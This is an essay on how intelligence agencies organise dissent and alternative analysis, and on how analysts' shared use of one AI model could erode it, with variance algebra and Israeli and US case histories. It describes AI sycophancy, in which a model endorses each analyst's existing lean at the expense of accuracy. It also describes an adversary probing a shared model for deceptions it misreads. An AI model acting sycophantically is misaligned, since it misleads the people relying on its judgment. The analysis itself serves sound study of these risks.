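# Preserving dissent and alternative analysis when every analyst consults the same AI model

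## How intelligence agencies organise dissent, and what a shared AI model changes

Intelligence analysts read secret and public reporting about foreign countries and write judgments for political leaders and military commanders. They often have to work out what a foreign leader intends from reports that are incomplete and sometimes deliberately misleading. They can settle on one explanation early and then read each new report as support for it. Agencies have long tried to guard against this with alternative analysis, any organised effort to develop explanations or forecasts that differ from an agency's prevailing view.

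The CIA plans to give analysts AI "coworkers" that will help draft key judgments, its deputy director said in April 2026 (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). If many analysts ask the same model a question before forming their own views, they may agree because they used the same model, and a reader could easily mistake that for agreement about the evidence.

### From raw reports to a recorded dissent

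In an invented case, Country X has moved two armoured brigades towards its border, and the White House wants to know whether X will attack its neighbour within 60 days. Satellite images show the brigades and a new fuel depot. In an intercepted call, an officer complains about cancelled leave. A source close to X's cabinet reports that the president wants concessions on a border treaty and does not want war. A provincial newspaper mentions an army blood drive. Most of this evidence fits more than one explanation. For example, an army can cancel leave because it is preparing to invade or because it wants to look as if it is.

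In the United States the most formal answer to such a question is a National Intelligence Estimate. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside experts under the Director of National Intelligence, produces it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) describes the steps. The agencies first receive terms of reference, which define the main issues and divide up the drafting. Defining the issues already involves choices, such as whether a missile strike or the seizure of one village counts as an attack. One or more analysts write a draft. Senior officials from all the agencies then go through it together, which insiders call coordination and which can take a long time. Finally the agency heads and the Director consider the text. Busy readers rely on the estimate's short conclusions, called key judgments. An agency that still disagrees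 can include its view in the text or in a footnote, but the estimate's conclusions count as the Director's official position.

For country X, the key judgment might read "an attack within 60 days is unlikely", with a footnote in which one agency calls an attack likely because X has stored more fuel than a bluff needs. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), defines such words by probability range. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "roughly even chance" means 45% to 55%, and "likely" means 55% to 80%. An analyst at 22% and an analyst at 44% therefore both write "unlikely", which can hide a fair amount of disagreement.

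Coordination can remove more of the dissent. According to the Congressional Research Service, John McLaughlin, who ran the estimates process as deputy director of central intelligence, told the 9/11 Commission's staff that negotiation waters judgments down. A 2004 review by senior intelligence officials, quoted in the same account, found that the drafters of an estimate are usually the analysts whose earlier work it draws on, and that preparing one consists mostly of compiling old judgments and debating points of disagreement. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons took four weeks under intense pressure. An estimate on country X that took as long would use nearly half of the 60 days, so analysts would probably write something shorter, following the same steps in less time.

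### Ways of organising disagreement

Some methods don't need a dissenter. Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step procedures for setting out reasoning so that colleagues can check it. In one, called analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts draw a grid with the explanations along the top and the reports down the side, then mark which reports count against which explanations. For example, a report of cancelled military leave fits both an invasion and a bluff, so it hardly helps analysts choose between them. A report of a blood drive fits a bluff less well, because donated blood keeps for only about six weeks.

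"What If?" analysis works backwards from an event. In the version in the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies' *Red Team Handbook* (2012), a US Army manual, analysts assume that the unlikely event has already happened, choose a plausible trigger, work out what must have occurred at each stage, and list signs to watch for. For example, they might assume that X's tanks crossed the border on day 61 and ask what had to be in place by day 40. Perhaps ammunition had to leave the depots and reservists had to report for duty. Those signs go on a watch list even if the office still thinks an attack is unlikely.

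Devil's advocacy means assigning a person, unit or system to argue against the prevailing view, regardless of what they believe. In an office that expects a bluff, the devil's advocate would build the best case for an attack and ask why everyone trusts the cabinet source. Her colleagues know she is playing a part. Authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the dissenting view, such as a logistics specialist who has looked at the fuel depot and expects a war.

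A red cell is a standing unit that writes unconventional analysis or reasons from an adversary's position. The Army handbook describes a method that such a unit could use. People who know the adversary's language and culture write first-person memos to or from the foreign leader. They include no caveats and rarely clear the memos with other experts. For country X, the memo might come from an adviser who warns the president that he will lose the army's loyalty if he backs down now, a motive that no satellite image would show. According to the handbook, assembling such a team takes a lot of time, and analysts never fully escape their own experience.

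In competitive analysis, two or more teams assess the same question separately and then compare results. If one team puts the chance of attack at 25% and the other at 60%, the reader can see that the evidence does not settle the matter. This works only if the teams do not borrow from each other or from a common source, and a shared AI model could easily become such a source.

In 2005, a presidential commission on the intelligence failures over weapons of mass destruction wrote that contrarian groups "must be licensed to be troublesome", a passage the handbook quotes. The commission added that they must not just take a harder line. If the office already expects an adversary to attack, the contrarian's job is to argue that the adversary is bluffing.

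### What the law and Directive 203 require

The U.S. Congress made alternative analysis a duty in the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. Section 1017 orders the Director of National Intelligence to establish a process and assign a person or office to ensure that agencies conduct alternative analysis of the information and conclusions in their products "as appropriate". Under section 1019, a reviewer who does not help produce any specific product must regularly examine finished work and should check, among other things, whether it incorporates alternative analyses "where appropriate". Section 1020 gives analysts in the Director's own office someone to approach about politicisation, bias or poor tradecraft. Another provision of the act, now in the U.S. Code, requires national estimates to include "alternative views held by elements of the intelligence community", meaning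 agencies or parts of departments that do intelligence work.

Under the fourth tradecraft standard in Directive 203, products should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, particularly when uncertainty is large or an improbable event would have a high impact. The question about X meets both conditions. For each alternative, the product should discuss points such as its assumptions, likelihood or implications for US interests, and list indicators that would make it more or less probable. Under the seventh standard, which covers dissent between agencies, analysts should fully consider significant differences and bring them to the attention of customers, the officials who read the product. The directive also provides for an ombuds, a confidential adviser to whom analysts throughout the community can take concerns about objectivity, usually after trying their own agency's procedures.

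These rules could fail to preserve dissent when analysts share a model, because they mostly concern what the finished product contains. An analyst could meet the fourth standard by asking the model that suggested the main judgment to suggest two alternatives as well. The duty to report differences applies only once differences exist, so if every agency consulted one model and came away agreeing, they would have nothing to report. The right to appear in an estimate belongs to agencies. A lone analyst who disagrees with her own agency can go to the ombuds about bias or bad tradecraft, but neither text entitles her to a footnote. The directive does tell analysts to be "alert to influence by existing analytic positions or judgments". One could stretch that to cover a model's answer, though in 2015 the drafters presumably had earlier reports in mind.

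### What a language model is

A language model is a program containing billions of numbers called weights. Developers run enormous amounts of text through it and adjust the weights to make it better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given any text, the trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To produce an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

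A model with only this training continues text. Given a question about country X, it might produce a news story or a list of further questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers. They also have people or other programs score its answers, and adjust the weights to make the kinds of answer that score well more probable. If the people who score the answers prefer measured, conventional ones, unusual answers become rarer. If they prefer answers that agree with them, the result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

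Everyone who opens the same assistant uses the same model weights. Random sampling of tokens varies the wording between conversations, and sometimes the substance, but similar questions produce nearly the same token probabilities. An agency makes the answers even more alike if it gives every analyst's assistant the same standing instructions and search tool.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model, asked for the best explanation of X's build-up, names a limited border raid 15% of the time before post-training and 2% of the time afterwards. If twenty analysts each ask once, the chance that none of them gets the raid as an answer rises from about 4% (0.85²⁰) before post-training to about 67% (0.98²⁰) afterwards. The model can still discuss a raid at length with anyone who brings it up, but analysts whose answers didn't mention one have less reason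 to ask about it. Analysts who phrase their questions differently, or who keep asking, would recover some of the lost variety.

### Twenty analysts, one model

Suppose twenty analysts, four from each of five agencies, are working on the question about X, and each asks the model before doing anything else.

The start of the model's answer can narrow the analysts' views. If it treats the build-up as pressure over the border treaty, all twenty start thinking about what X wants from the treaty, including the one who would otherwise have started from a feud inside X's army. If the staff who write the terms of reference also use the model, its framing becomes the official one.

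A shared model also affects which evidence analysts see. Suppose there are 400 reports and the model summarises the fifteen it ranks highest. Twenty analysts skimming all 400 would each miss a lot, but they would miss different things. If each has an independent 10% chance of noticing the report of the blood drive, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. With a shared summary, the report has one chance of being picked out instead of twenty. The summary may still be the better choice, since a model that includes the report 95% of the time does better than the twenty skimmers. But when the model leaves it out, all twenty analysts miss it.

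The model's list of hypotheses might have four entries: invasion, limited raid, bluff and exercise. It may include something a tired analyst would have forgotten, but it leaves out a local commander who starts a clash without orders. In the Army handbook's brainstorming method, people write their ideas on separate notes before anyone sorts them. The handbook allows about an hour to set the rules, relax the group and use up the conventional wisdom, because the creative ideas come only after that. A model produces a finished-looking list in seconds, and an analyst who stops there stops at roughly the point where, according to the handbook, the creative ideas begin.

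When analysts write their drafts, they carry over the shared framing, evidence and hypotheses, and often use the same likelihood term. If a reviewer then asks the same model whether a draft covers the plausible alternatives, the answer will probably be yes, because the draft and the check come from the same source. When five agencies bring similar drafts to coordination, officials may well treat the similarity as corroboration, and no agency asks for a footnote to record dissent.

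Analysts were never fully independent of one another, because they read much of the same reporting and know the published line. The effect of a shared model depends on how much more alike it makes their thinking and on how good it is. If its forecasts are better than the analysts' own, following them makes most analysts more accurate, although the group becomes worse at catching the model's mistakes.

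So far the model has pulled everyone towards one answer. This is convergence, a fall in the variety of judgments or arguments across people. A sycophantic model would instead endorse whatever each of the same twenty analysts already leans towards. In the invented figures below, convergence moves each analyst four-fifths of the way to the model's 30% estimate of the chance of attack, while sycophancy moves each one eight percentage points further from 50%.

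| Analysts | Estimate before asking | After convergence | After sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 29% | 17% |
| 6 | 40% | 32% | 32% |
| 4 | 70% | 38% | 78% |

Before consulting the model, four of the twenty analysts would call an attack "likely". After convergence, all twenty estimates fall inside the directive's band for "unlikely", and no dissent remains. After sycophancy, the four still dissent, and the gap between the highest and lowest estimates has grown from 45 points to 61. An agency that counted dissents would find nothing wrong in the sycophancy case, even though nearly everyone has become more certain without learning anything new about X, and nobody has had to face the best argument on the other side.

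Which of the two happens probably depends a good deal on how the analyst asks. "Will X attack within 60 days?" reveals no opinion for the model to agree with, so the analyst gets its standard answer. "I think X is bluffing, please check my reasoning" invites agreement. The effects can also add up. If sixteen of the twenty people in an office already lean towards thinking X is bluffing, agreeing with each of them separately entrenches the majority.

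Fixing either flattery or convergence can leave the other problem unchanged or make it worse. An assistant that always challenges its user avoids flattery, but if it gives all twenty analysts the same counterargument, their views may converge. Giving the agencies different models could reduce convergence, provided the models really do differ, but each model might still flatter every analyst who uses it.

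## Theory: why independent errors matter

Suppose the twenty analysts working on country X each estimate how many days of fuel X has stored near the border, and their office averages the answers. Some guess high and others low, so their errors partly cancel. Averaging can't remove an error they all share, such as one from a faulty reference table that everyone used for the size of the depot's tanks. A shared AI model can reduce the errors that would have cancelled anyway while adding a shared one, and a little algebra shows when the benefit outweighs the harm.

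### The variance of an average

An analyst's error is her estimate minus the true value. Assume that each analyst's errors average zero over many questions and that all the analysts are equally good, meaning that their errors have the same average square, the variance σ². The error correlation ρ measures how much two analysts tend to err in the same direction on the same questions. It is 0 if one analyst's error gives no clue to the other's, and 1 if they always make the same error.

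The error of the average is (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n. Squaring the sum in brackets gives n squares, each averaging σ², and n(n − 1) products of two different analysts' errors, each averaging ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses this formula to work out how many correlated ratings match a given number of independent ones. With independent errors the variance would be σ²/n. Comparing the two expressions gives the effective number of judgments, meaning the number of independent judgments that would be as informative as the n correlated ones:

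n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 20 and σ² = 1, the average would have a variance of 0.05 if the errors were independent. At ρ = 0.2, the variance is 0.24, so the twenty analysts are equivalent to about 4.2 independent ones. Adding more analysts barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is five here. *RoPoLL* (2026), which is about panels of AI judges, calls this a saturation law.

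Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this idea to AI models and estimated that nine were equivalent to about two independent ones. The formula assumes equal analysts. When some are much more error-prone than others, the effective number no longer translates directly into the variance of the raw average (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026).

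### An assistant that helps every analyst and hurts the average

One can treat each analyst's error as the sum of a shared part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n estimates divides only the private variance by n. In the example, the shared variance is 0.2 and the private variance is 0.8, so the average has variance 0.2 + 0.8/20 = 0.24, as before.

If all twenty analysts now use an assistant that cuts each one's variance from 1 to 0.4 but raises the correlation to 0.8, the shared part becomes 0.32 and the private part 0.08, so the average has variance 0.32 + 0.08/20 = 0.324. Each analyst's variance falls by 60%, but the variance of the office's average rises by 35%. The average gets worse because the assistant increases the shared error, which averaging can't reduce. The assistant also removes nine-tenths of the private error, but averaging would have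 removed most of that anyway.

| | Individual variance | ρ | Variance of the average of 20 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| Assistant | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.324 | 1.2 |
| Better assistant | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.203 | 1.2 |

At ρ = 0.8 the break-even point is an individual variance of about 0.30 (0.24/0.81). Below that, the group gains too, as in the bottom row, where the effective number is still only 1.2. So a low effective number means that the analysts duplicate one another, but it does not mean the office has become less accurate. With the assistant in the middle row, an office of six breaks even, a smaller office gains and a larger one loses.

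Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, compared private and shared error in an experiment on 600 people in groups of four. Each group estimated the temperature of a room over 25 rounds. Everyone saw an accurate thermometer, but the researchers had warned that it might be wrong. From the second round, participants also saw one another's previous estimates. In some groups the software distorted each estimate separately for every reader, while in others it distorted each estimate once, so several readers saw the same wrong number. In theory, shared distortion adds N − 1 times as much variance to the average of a group of N as private distortion does, which is three times as much for four people and nineteen for twenty. The groups with shared distortion did spend more rounds clustered around a wrong value. They followed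 their peers no more closely than the other groups did, but the numbers they followed contained the same errors. A mistake in an AI summary read by a whole office would have much the same effect.

### When convergence is a gain

Agencies often don't average their analysts' judgments. One drafter writes the assessment and a policymaker reads it. If the policymaker never hears from the other nineteen analysts, their independence doesn't help. Only the individual variance matters to that reader, and even the assistant in the middle row cuts it from 1 to 0.4.

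*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares showing people the AI's advice before they decide with having people and the AI judge separately and then combining their judgments. When the AI is more accurate, people who readily accept its advice can do better than the combined judgments, even if they are poor at telling its good advice from its bad. When the people are more accurate, the combined judgments tend to do better.

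An office can sometimes get both benefits by having analysts write down their estimates before opening the assistant. Suppose the average of their estimates keeps its variance of 0.24, and the model's answer has a variance of 0.32. If the two errors were independent, a plain average of the two numbers would have a variance of (0.24 + 0.32)/4 = 0.14, less than half the 0.324 that the same people reach by consulting the model first. The real gain would be smaller, because the model and the analysts read much of the same reporting.

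### The diversity prediction theorem

The variance formula describes averages over many questions. Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem holds exactly for any single question, whether or not the estimates are independent. If x₁, …, xₙ are the estimates, x̄ their average and θ the truth, then

(x̄ − θ)² = mean of (xᵢ − θ)² − mean of (xᵢ − x̄)²

In words, the squared error of the average equals the mean individual squared error minus the spread of the estimates. We can prove this by writing xᵢ − θ as (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − θ), squaring it, and taking the mean over the analysts. The cross term is 2(x̄ − θ) times the mean of (xᵢ − x̄), which is zero because deviations from an average sum to zero. The mean individual squared error is therefore the spread plus the squared error of the average, and rearranging gives the theorem.

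The twenty analysts' hypothetical forecasts for country X, before and after they asked the model, illustrate this. Suppose X attacks, so that θ = 1. Each squared error is then a Brier score, the squared difference between a probability forecast and an outcome coded 0 or 1. Lower scores are better.

| If X attacks | Mean individual squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
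| Before asking | 0.407 | 0.029 | 0.378 |
| After convergence | 0.468 | 0.001 | 0.466 |
| After sycophancy | 0.493 | 0.053 | 0.440 |

Sycophancy nearly doubled the spread, but the pooled forecast still got worse because the individual errors grew by more than the spread did. If X stays at home instead, the pooled error falls from 0.148 to 0.100 after convergence and to 0.114 after sycophancy, but only by luck, because both happened to move the average downwards.

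Increasing the spread can also increase individual errors, so it doesn't necessarily make the average more accurate, despite the minus sign in the theorem. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) argues that the theorem guarantees only that the average does no worse than the mean individual. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives an example in which the spread rises from 0.04 to 0.14 and the squared error of the average becomes more than forty times larger.

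Spread among estimates is useful when it comes from analysts who know different things or reason differently, because their errors then offset one another. Adding random spread makes an office look more diverse but makes its average forecast slightly worse. Suppose an agency, worried about convergence, has the assistant add an independent random number with variance τ² to each of twenty analysts' estimates. On average, the mean individual squared error rises by τ² but the spread rises by only 0.95τ², so the squared error of the average rises by the difference, 0.05τ².

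The theorem also shows how convergence affects individuals. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) derives from it that the change in mean individual error equals the change in the group's error plus the change in spread. If all twenty analysts adopt the average of their estimates, the group's error does not change and the mean individual error falls by the entire original spread. Analysts become more accurate on average, although nobody has learned anything new about X.

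### Majority votes and the missing dissent

The classic result for yes-or-no questions is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters judge independently and each is right with the same probability p above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows, because the share of correct votes settles near p. Three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78.4% of the time. If p is below one half, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows.

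Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, examined what the person reading the votes would see, counting a panel as visibly split when each side has at least two votes. With twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. But all twenty are right only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and exactly one is wrong 27% of the time. Nearly all of the remaining 61% are visible splits. An official who takes a visible split as a sign that something has gone wrong would usually be mistaken.

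A closer split should worry the reader more. When fourteen advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is eight to six. If each adviser's accuracy is below 80%, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority as the panel grows. At 70%, this first happens with fourteen advisers.

This gives a baseline for how often independent judges ought to disagree. When a panel splits less often than that, and easy questions or unequal ability don't explain the gap, Sasahara and colleagues call the shortfall a dissent deficit and treat it as evidence that the members' errors depend on one another. In their simulations, fourteen independent advisers at 70% accuracy split on about 95% of questions. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 the figure was 82.5%, and at 0.5 it was 63%. (These correlations describe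 the hidden scores that generate the votes in the simulation, so they don't plug into the variance formula.)

Meanwhile, unanimous error became far more common. Fourteen independent advisers would all be wrong about once in 20 million questions. In the simulated panels, all fourteen were wrong about once in 2,000 questions at the lower correlation and once in 66 at the higher, and each time the reader would have seen them agree completely.

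An agency could look for a dissent deficit among its analysts by keeping their separate judgments on questions with known answers, and formal trials of assistants could use the same data. It would have to allow for how hard each question is, since analysts agree on easy questions without copying anyone. Finding no deficit wouldn't prove that analysts judge independently. Sasahara and colleagues construct a four-member panel that splits 40% of the time even though its votes are positively correlated, compared with 26% for an independent panel of the same accuracy.

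### Shared algorithms and personalised assistants

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows why agencies might keep using a shared model even when it makes the group worse off. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking. A random draw decides which firm picks first, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

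If both firms use the algorithm, the one that picks second always gets the runner-up on the shared list. With an independent ranking, it would often have a different first choice, who would still be available and would on average be better than a runner-up. Under two conditions that hold in several standard ranking models, there is always some level of algorithmic accuracy, above the human level, at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Neither firm then has a reason to switch on its own, even though both would do better if both used people.

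The losses in their examples are small. One is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's payoff falls from 0.552 to 0.551. In one common ranking model, sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves for a more general version that firms acting in their own interest always achieve at least half of the best possible total, provided each source of advice is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Without that condition, the loss has no limit.

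The hiring model fits intelligence work better when agencies are dividing up leads or sources than when they are writing judgments on the same question. Agencies dividing up leads face the same problem as the firms, because a second team on the same lead adds less than a team on a different one. The model fits judgments less well because one agency's use of a hypothesis doesn't stop another from using it.

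Raghavan has since argued the other side. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is "less problematic than its critics have supposed". They accept that several different algorithms are more informative than a single one that is only as good as each of them. But they argue that a system combining all of them can match or beat the separate ones, and that everyone could share it, though they are unsure whether anyone could build it in practice. Their argument is a good reply to objections to sharing itself, but it gives less support to an agency whose shared assistant is one model rather than a combination of several.

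Another proposal is to personalise the assistant. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models writers who repeatedly consult either a shared assistant or one that partly learns from their own text. If each writer puts 80% of the weight on the assistant's style and 20% on her own, a shared assistant shrinks the gap between any two writers to 20% of what it would otherwise be. If two-thirds of the material that updates each writer's assistant is her own text, 43% of the gap remains. In the model, writers also conform more than is best for the group, because each ignores the value of her distinctiveness to the others. Where distinctiveness has no such value, convergence is useful standardisation.

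The model is about style, and its result is less reassuring when applied to judgments. An assistant that learns from each analyst's own output preserves differences among analysts by feeding their own views back to them, which is close to sycophancy and adds no information.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates a kind of personalisation that does add some variety. A hundred researchers look for the best combination of twenty yes-or-no decisions, where the value of each choice depends on others. In each round, a researcher copies a successful neighbour, experiments alone or asks an assistant that covers ten of the decisions. One version of the assistant gives everyone the current best performer's settings. This cut the variety of approaches by 25% on average. It improved the final results only when the assistant's ten decisions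 were largely separable from the other ten and researchers used it in moderation. Capable communities often gained early but ended up worse off because everyone had settled on a decent solution too soon.

Drawing the advice at random from the top tenth of researchers helped only when the problem was separable. Unlike in the averaging example, random variety can help here because a searching group can keep its best find and discard the rest. A personalised assistant that told each researcher which single change would most improve her approach helped under a much wider range of conditions.

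The paper describes that assistant as highly idealised because it always knows which change is best. The simulated researchers also learn at once whether a change has worked, whereas an analyst may wait months to find out whether X was bluffing, or never find out. Questions like the one about X are probably also hard to separate into parts, because what a fuel depot means depends on what the president wants.

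### What averages miss

All of these measures reward general accuracy, but warning concerns rare events, which an average can hide almost completely. Imagine 100 military build-ups, two of which end in an attack. In one office, all twenty analysts say 5% every time. In another, nineteen do the same, but one says 60% in ten of the cases, including both attacks. The Brier score of the pooled forecast is 0.0205 in the first office and 0.0198 in the second, a difference too small for an evaluator to notice. Yet only the second office had any warning of the attacks, from an analyst who also raised eight false alarms. Pooling hides her warnings too, since the combined forecast in those ten cases is still below 8%. Sasahara and colleagues make an exception for such cases, saying that if a minority answer points to a serious risk, the warning should stay visible even when the system presents a single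 reconciled answer.

For warning, what matters is how likely everyone is to miss the same thing. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study this for several models that learn from one dataset. Suppose one kind of case makes up a thousandth of all cases and the dataset contains 1,000 examples. The chance that the dataset has no examples of that kind is about 37%. If it has none, five models that learn from it will probably all get such a case wrong, however accurate they are on other cases. If each model had its own dataset of 1,000, the chance that all five lacked an example would be 0.7%. Retraining on the same data with different random choices helps when a model's error came from those choices, but it can't supply a missing example. If a language model's training text included nothing about a certain kind of deception, asking the model again would probably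 not help much, nor would asking a second model trained on the same text.

The averages also hold only if questions aren't chosen to exploit anyone's weaknesses. A foreign government planning a deception does choose the question, and if it can use the same model as the analysts, or a similar one, it can test its plans. Suppose the model would misread any given deception only 10% of the time. A planner who tries thirty has a 96% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.9³⁰), if the model's failures are independent. The model's 90% accuracy offers little protection, and the same deception may well mislead everyone who relies on it. Twenty analysts who think for themselves are harder to prepare for, because the planner can't test deceptions on them.

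Hedden and Raghavan discuss a milder version of this in hiring, where applicants learn to game a single algorithm. They think the arguments about gaming and control point in both directions, partly because applicants need to be able to work towards a better result. That reason doesn't apply to a hostile government. But they also note that undesirable patterns may be easier to detect and remove when everyone uses one algorithm. The analysts' agency could have a red cell try to deceive the model before an adversary does, and if it found a blind spot, it would have only one model to repair.

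## Case histories of organised dissent

Inside an agency, a dissenting judgment is useful only if someone with authority reads it, takes it seriously and then does something differently. The theory leaves out these steps and counts the judgment as useful as soon as someone makes it. Since 1973, the United States and Israel have tried nearly every way of organising dissent. In several of their worst failures, someone had already put the right objection in writing.

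### Colby's devil's advocate, 1973 to 1975

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. In that day's Central Intelligence Bulletin, CIA analysts had written that neither side appeared bent on starting a war and that a war would be "suicidal" for Syria's president. William Colby, who had become director of central intelligence about a month before the attack, soon wrote to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that analysis needed "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus".

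Colby's staff began experimenting in January 1974, when Daniel Graham, the general who ran it, had one of his officers play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. By November the staff had tried the role three times. Graham thought it would help most with estimates that every agency approved year after year. He suggested printing an artificial dissent in an annex and labelling it as such.

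The staff then interviewed past and present managers for a study, *A Proposal for a "Challenge Mechanism" for the Intelligence Community* (November 1974). Most of them disliked the idea. They thought that colleagues would discount someone they knew was playing a role, which would push that person towards ever more extreme positions. Many papers had deadlines too short for a formal challenge. Several managers preferred to have working analysts argue while a draft was still easy to change. One asked what a policymaker could do, besides worry, with a second position that nobody at the agency believed.

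Richard Shryock, whose division wrote the study, answered that last point well by proposing that the devil's advocate address the analysts rather than the policymaker. The job was to remind experts that they might have overlooked or suppressed something, so it called for someone who did not share their preconceptions and did not read all the current reporting. In terms of the variance formula, Shryock was willing to accept a less accurate judge to get one whose errors differed from the experts' errors.

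The study's drafters also noticed that managers were most willing to accept the designs least likely to have any effect. The proposal that reached Colby in February 1975 fits that description fairly well. It left the national intelligence officers, the senior officials who oversee estimates, responsible for making sure minority views were heard. Their chief, George Carver, could appoint a devil's advocate when a paper was unusually important, clearly controversial or dangerous if wrong, but he had just attacked the idea in a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy". He accepted that majorities are sometimes wrong but thought it "rash" to assume that they always are.

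The surviving documents contain no decision by Colby. Parts of the idea came back in 1977, when the CIA created a small panel of senior outsiders to review major papers, partly as devil's advocates. In 1982 the panel was still recommending a trial of the technique on one or two subjects.

### The Israeli unit and the warnings of September 2023

Israel, which had suffered the attack, went much further. Its military intelligence directorate, Aman, had believed that Egypt would not go to war without enough air power to win. *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?* (Oren, 2022) recounts that on the eve of the war the director of naval intelligence warned the fleet to expect one, because Egyptian ships were moving oddly. But naval intelligence was a junior service with a narrow brief, and Aman was responsible for the national assessment.

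After the 1973 Yom Kippur War, a commission led by Israel's chief justice, Shimon Agranat, recommended that more agencies produce their own assessments. Aman, the military intelligence directorate, also set up a devil's advocate unit called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely".

On paper, the unit had everything that Colby's critics refused him. Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, describes a staff of experienced officers who were well regarded by the analysts they criticised and whose memos went straight to the head of military intelligence and all major decision makers. The staff also wrote papers on drastic changes for the worse that nobody in the defence establishment expected. Even junior analysts could write a "different opinion" memo against their own department, and according to Kuperwasser senior officers did not hold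 it against them. His account is valuable but not neutral, since until 2006 he ran the research division whose work the unit criticised. He concedes in a footnote that analysts seldom used the memos, and suggests that the official assessments may already have absorbed their views. It is also possible that junior analysts in an army did not believe they could dissent without harming their careers.

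Three Israeli intelligence specialists with access to internal documents wrote a Hebrew history of the unit. They found that its effectiveness rose and fell with the intelligence chief's trust in the person running it, according to *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), Kobi Michael's review of the book for the Israeli research institute INSS. The unit's protection was real, but much of it therefore depended on that one relationship. A unit whose job is to challenge the research division also strains its relations with that division, and can lose its place in the discussions where assessments take shape.

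By 2023 the Devil's Advocate Unit of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) consisted of one civilian employee and a few reservists, according to Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*. The prevailing view was that Hamas wanted quiet, but the unit's head warned four times in the weeks before the 7 October attack from Gaza that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. His reasons were that Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and that the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. He circulated papers on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an annual assessment session on the 26th, and argued the point again the next day in front of the head of military intelligence. The Israeli broadcaster Channel 12 reported these warnings from a letter he wrote after the attack, and The Times of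 Israel summarises its report in *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*.

He wrote the letter on 3 December, two months after the attack, which is a reason for some caution about his account. Even if he recalled the warning accurately, it gave an adversary, a motive and the word "soon", and a general who believed it would still have had to guess whether to prepare for rockets or an invasion.

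Far more junior people had the missing details. Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault, which it called Jericho Wall. In July a sergeant in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence service, warned that a Hamas exercise had closely followed the plan. She kept writing, and in her last email, a few days before the attack, she told several officers that Hamas had practised the plan and could carry it out on command. A lieutenant colonel replied to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." Soldiers watching the border cameras, nearly all of them young women, reported men with maps examining the fence and digging beside it. According to Hanauer and Connell, one commander threatened to court-martial a soldier if she kept talking "nonsense".

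These were authentic dissenters, but Amos Malka, a former head of military intelligence, has argued that their warnings never reached the top of the directorate or the government. The man with access to the top made an argument about regional politics, while the sergeant who had matched the exercise to the plan wrote to superiors who disagreed with her. The quoted passages of his letter do not mention her reports, though the two warnings would have been far more persuasive together.

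An earlier alarm may have made things worse. According to some reports, Hamas first planned to attack on the eve of Passover that spring and called it off after noticing that Israeli forces had changed their posture. If so, the army treated a correct warning as a false alarm.

The first known request by a senior commander for an alternative analysis on Gaza came about three hours before Hamas attacked on 7 October. Aides woke Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, at 3:30, and he told Aman to re-examine its information on the assumption that Hamas might want a war after all.

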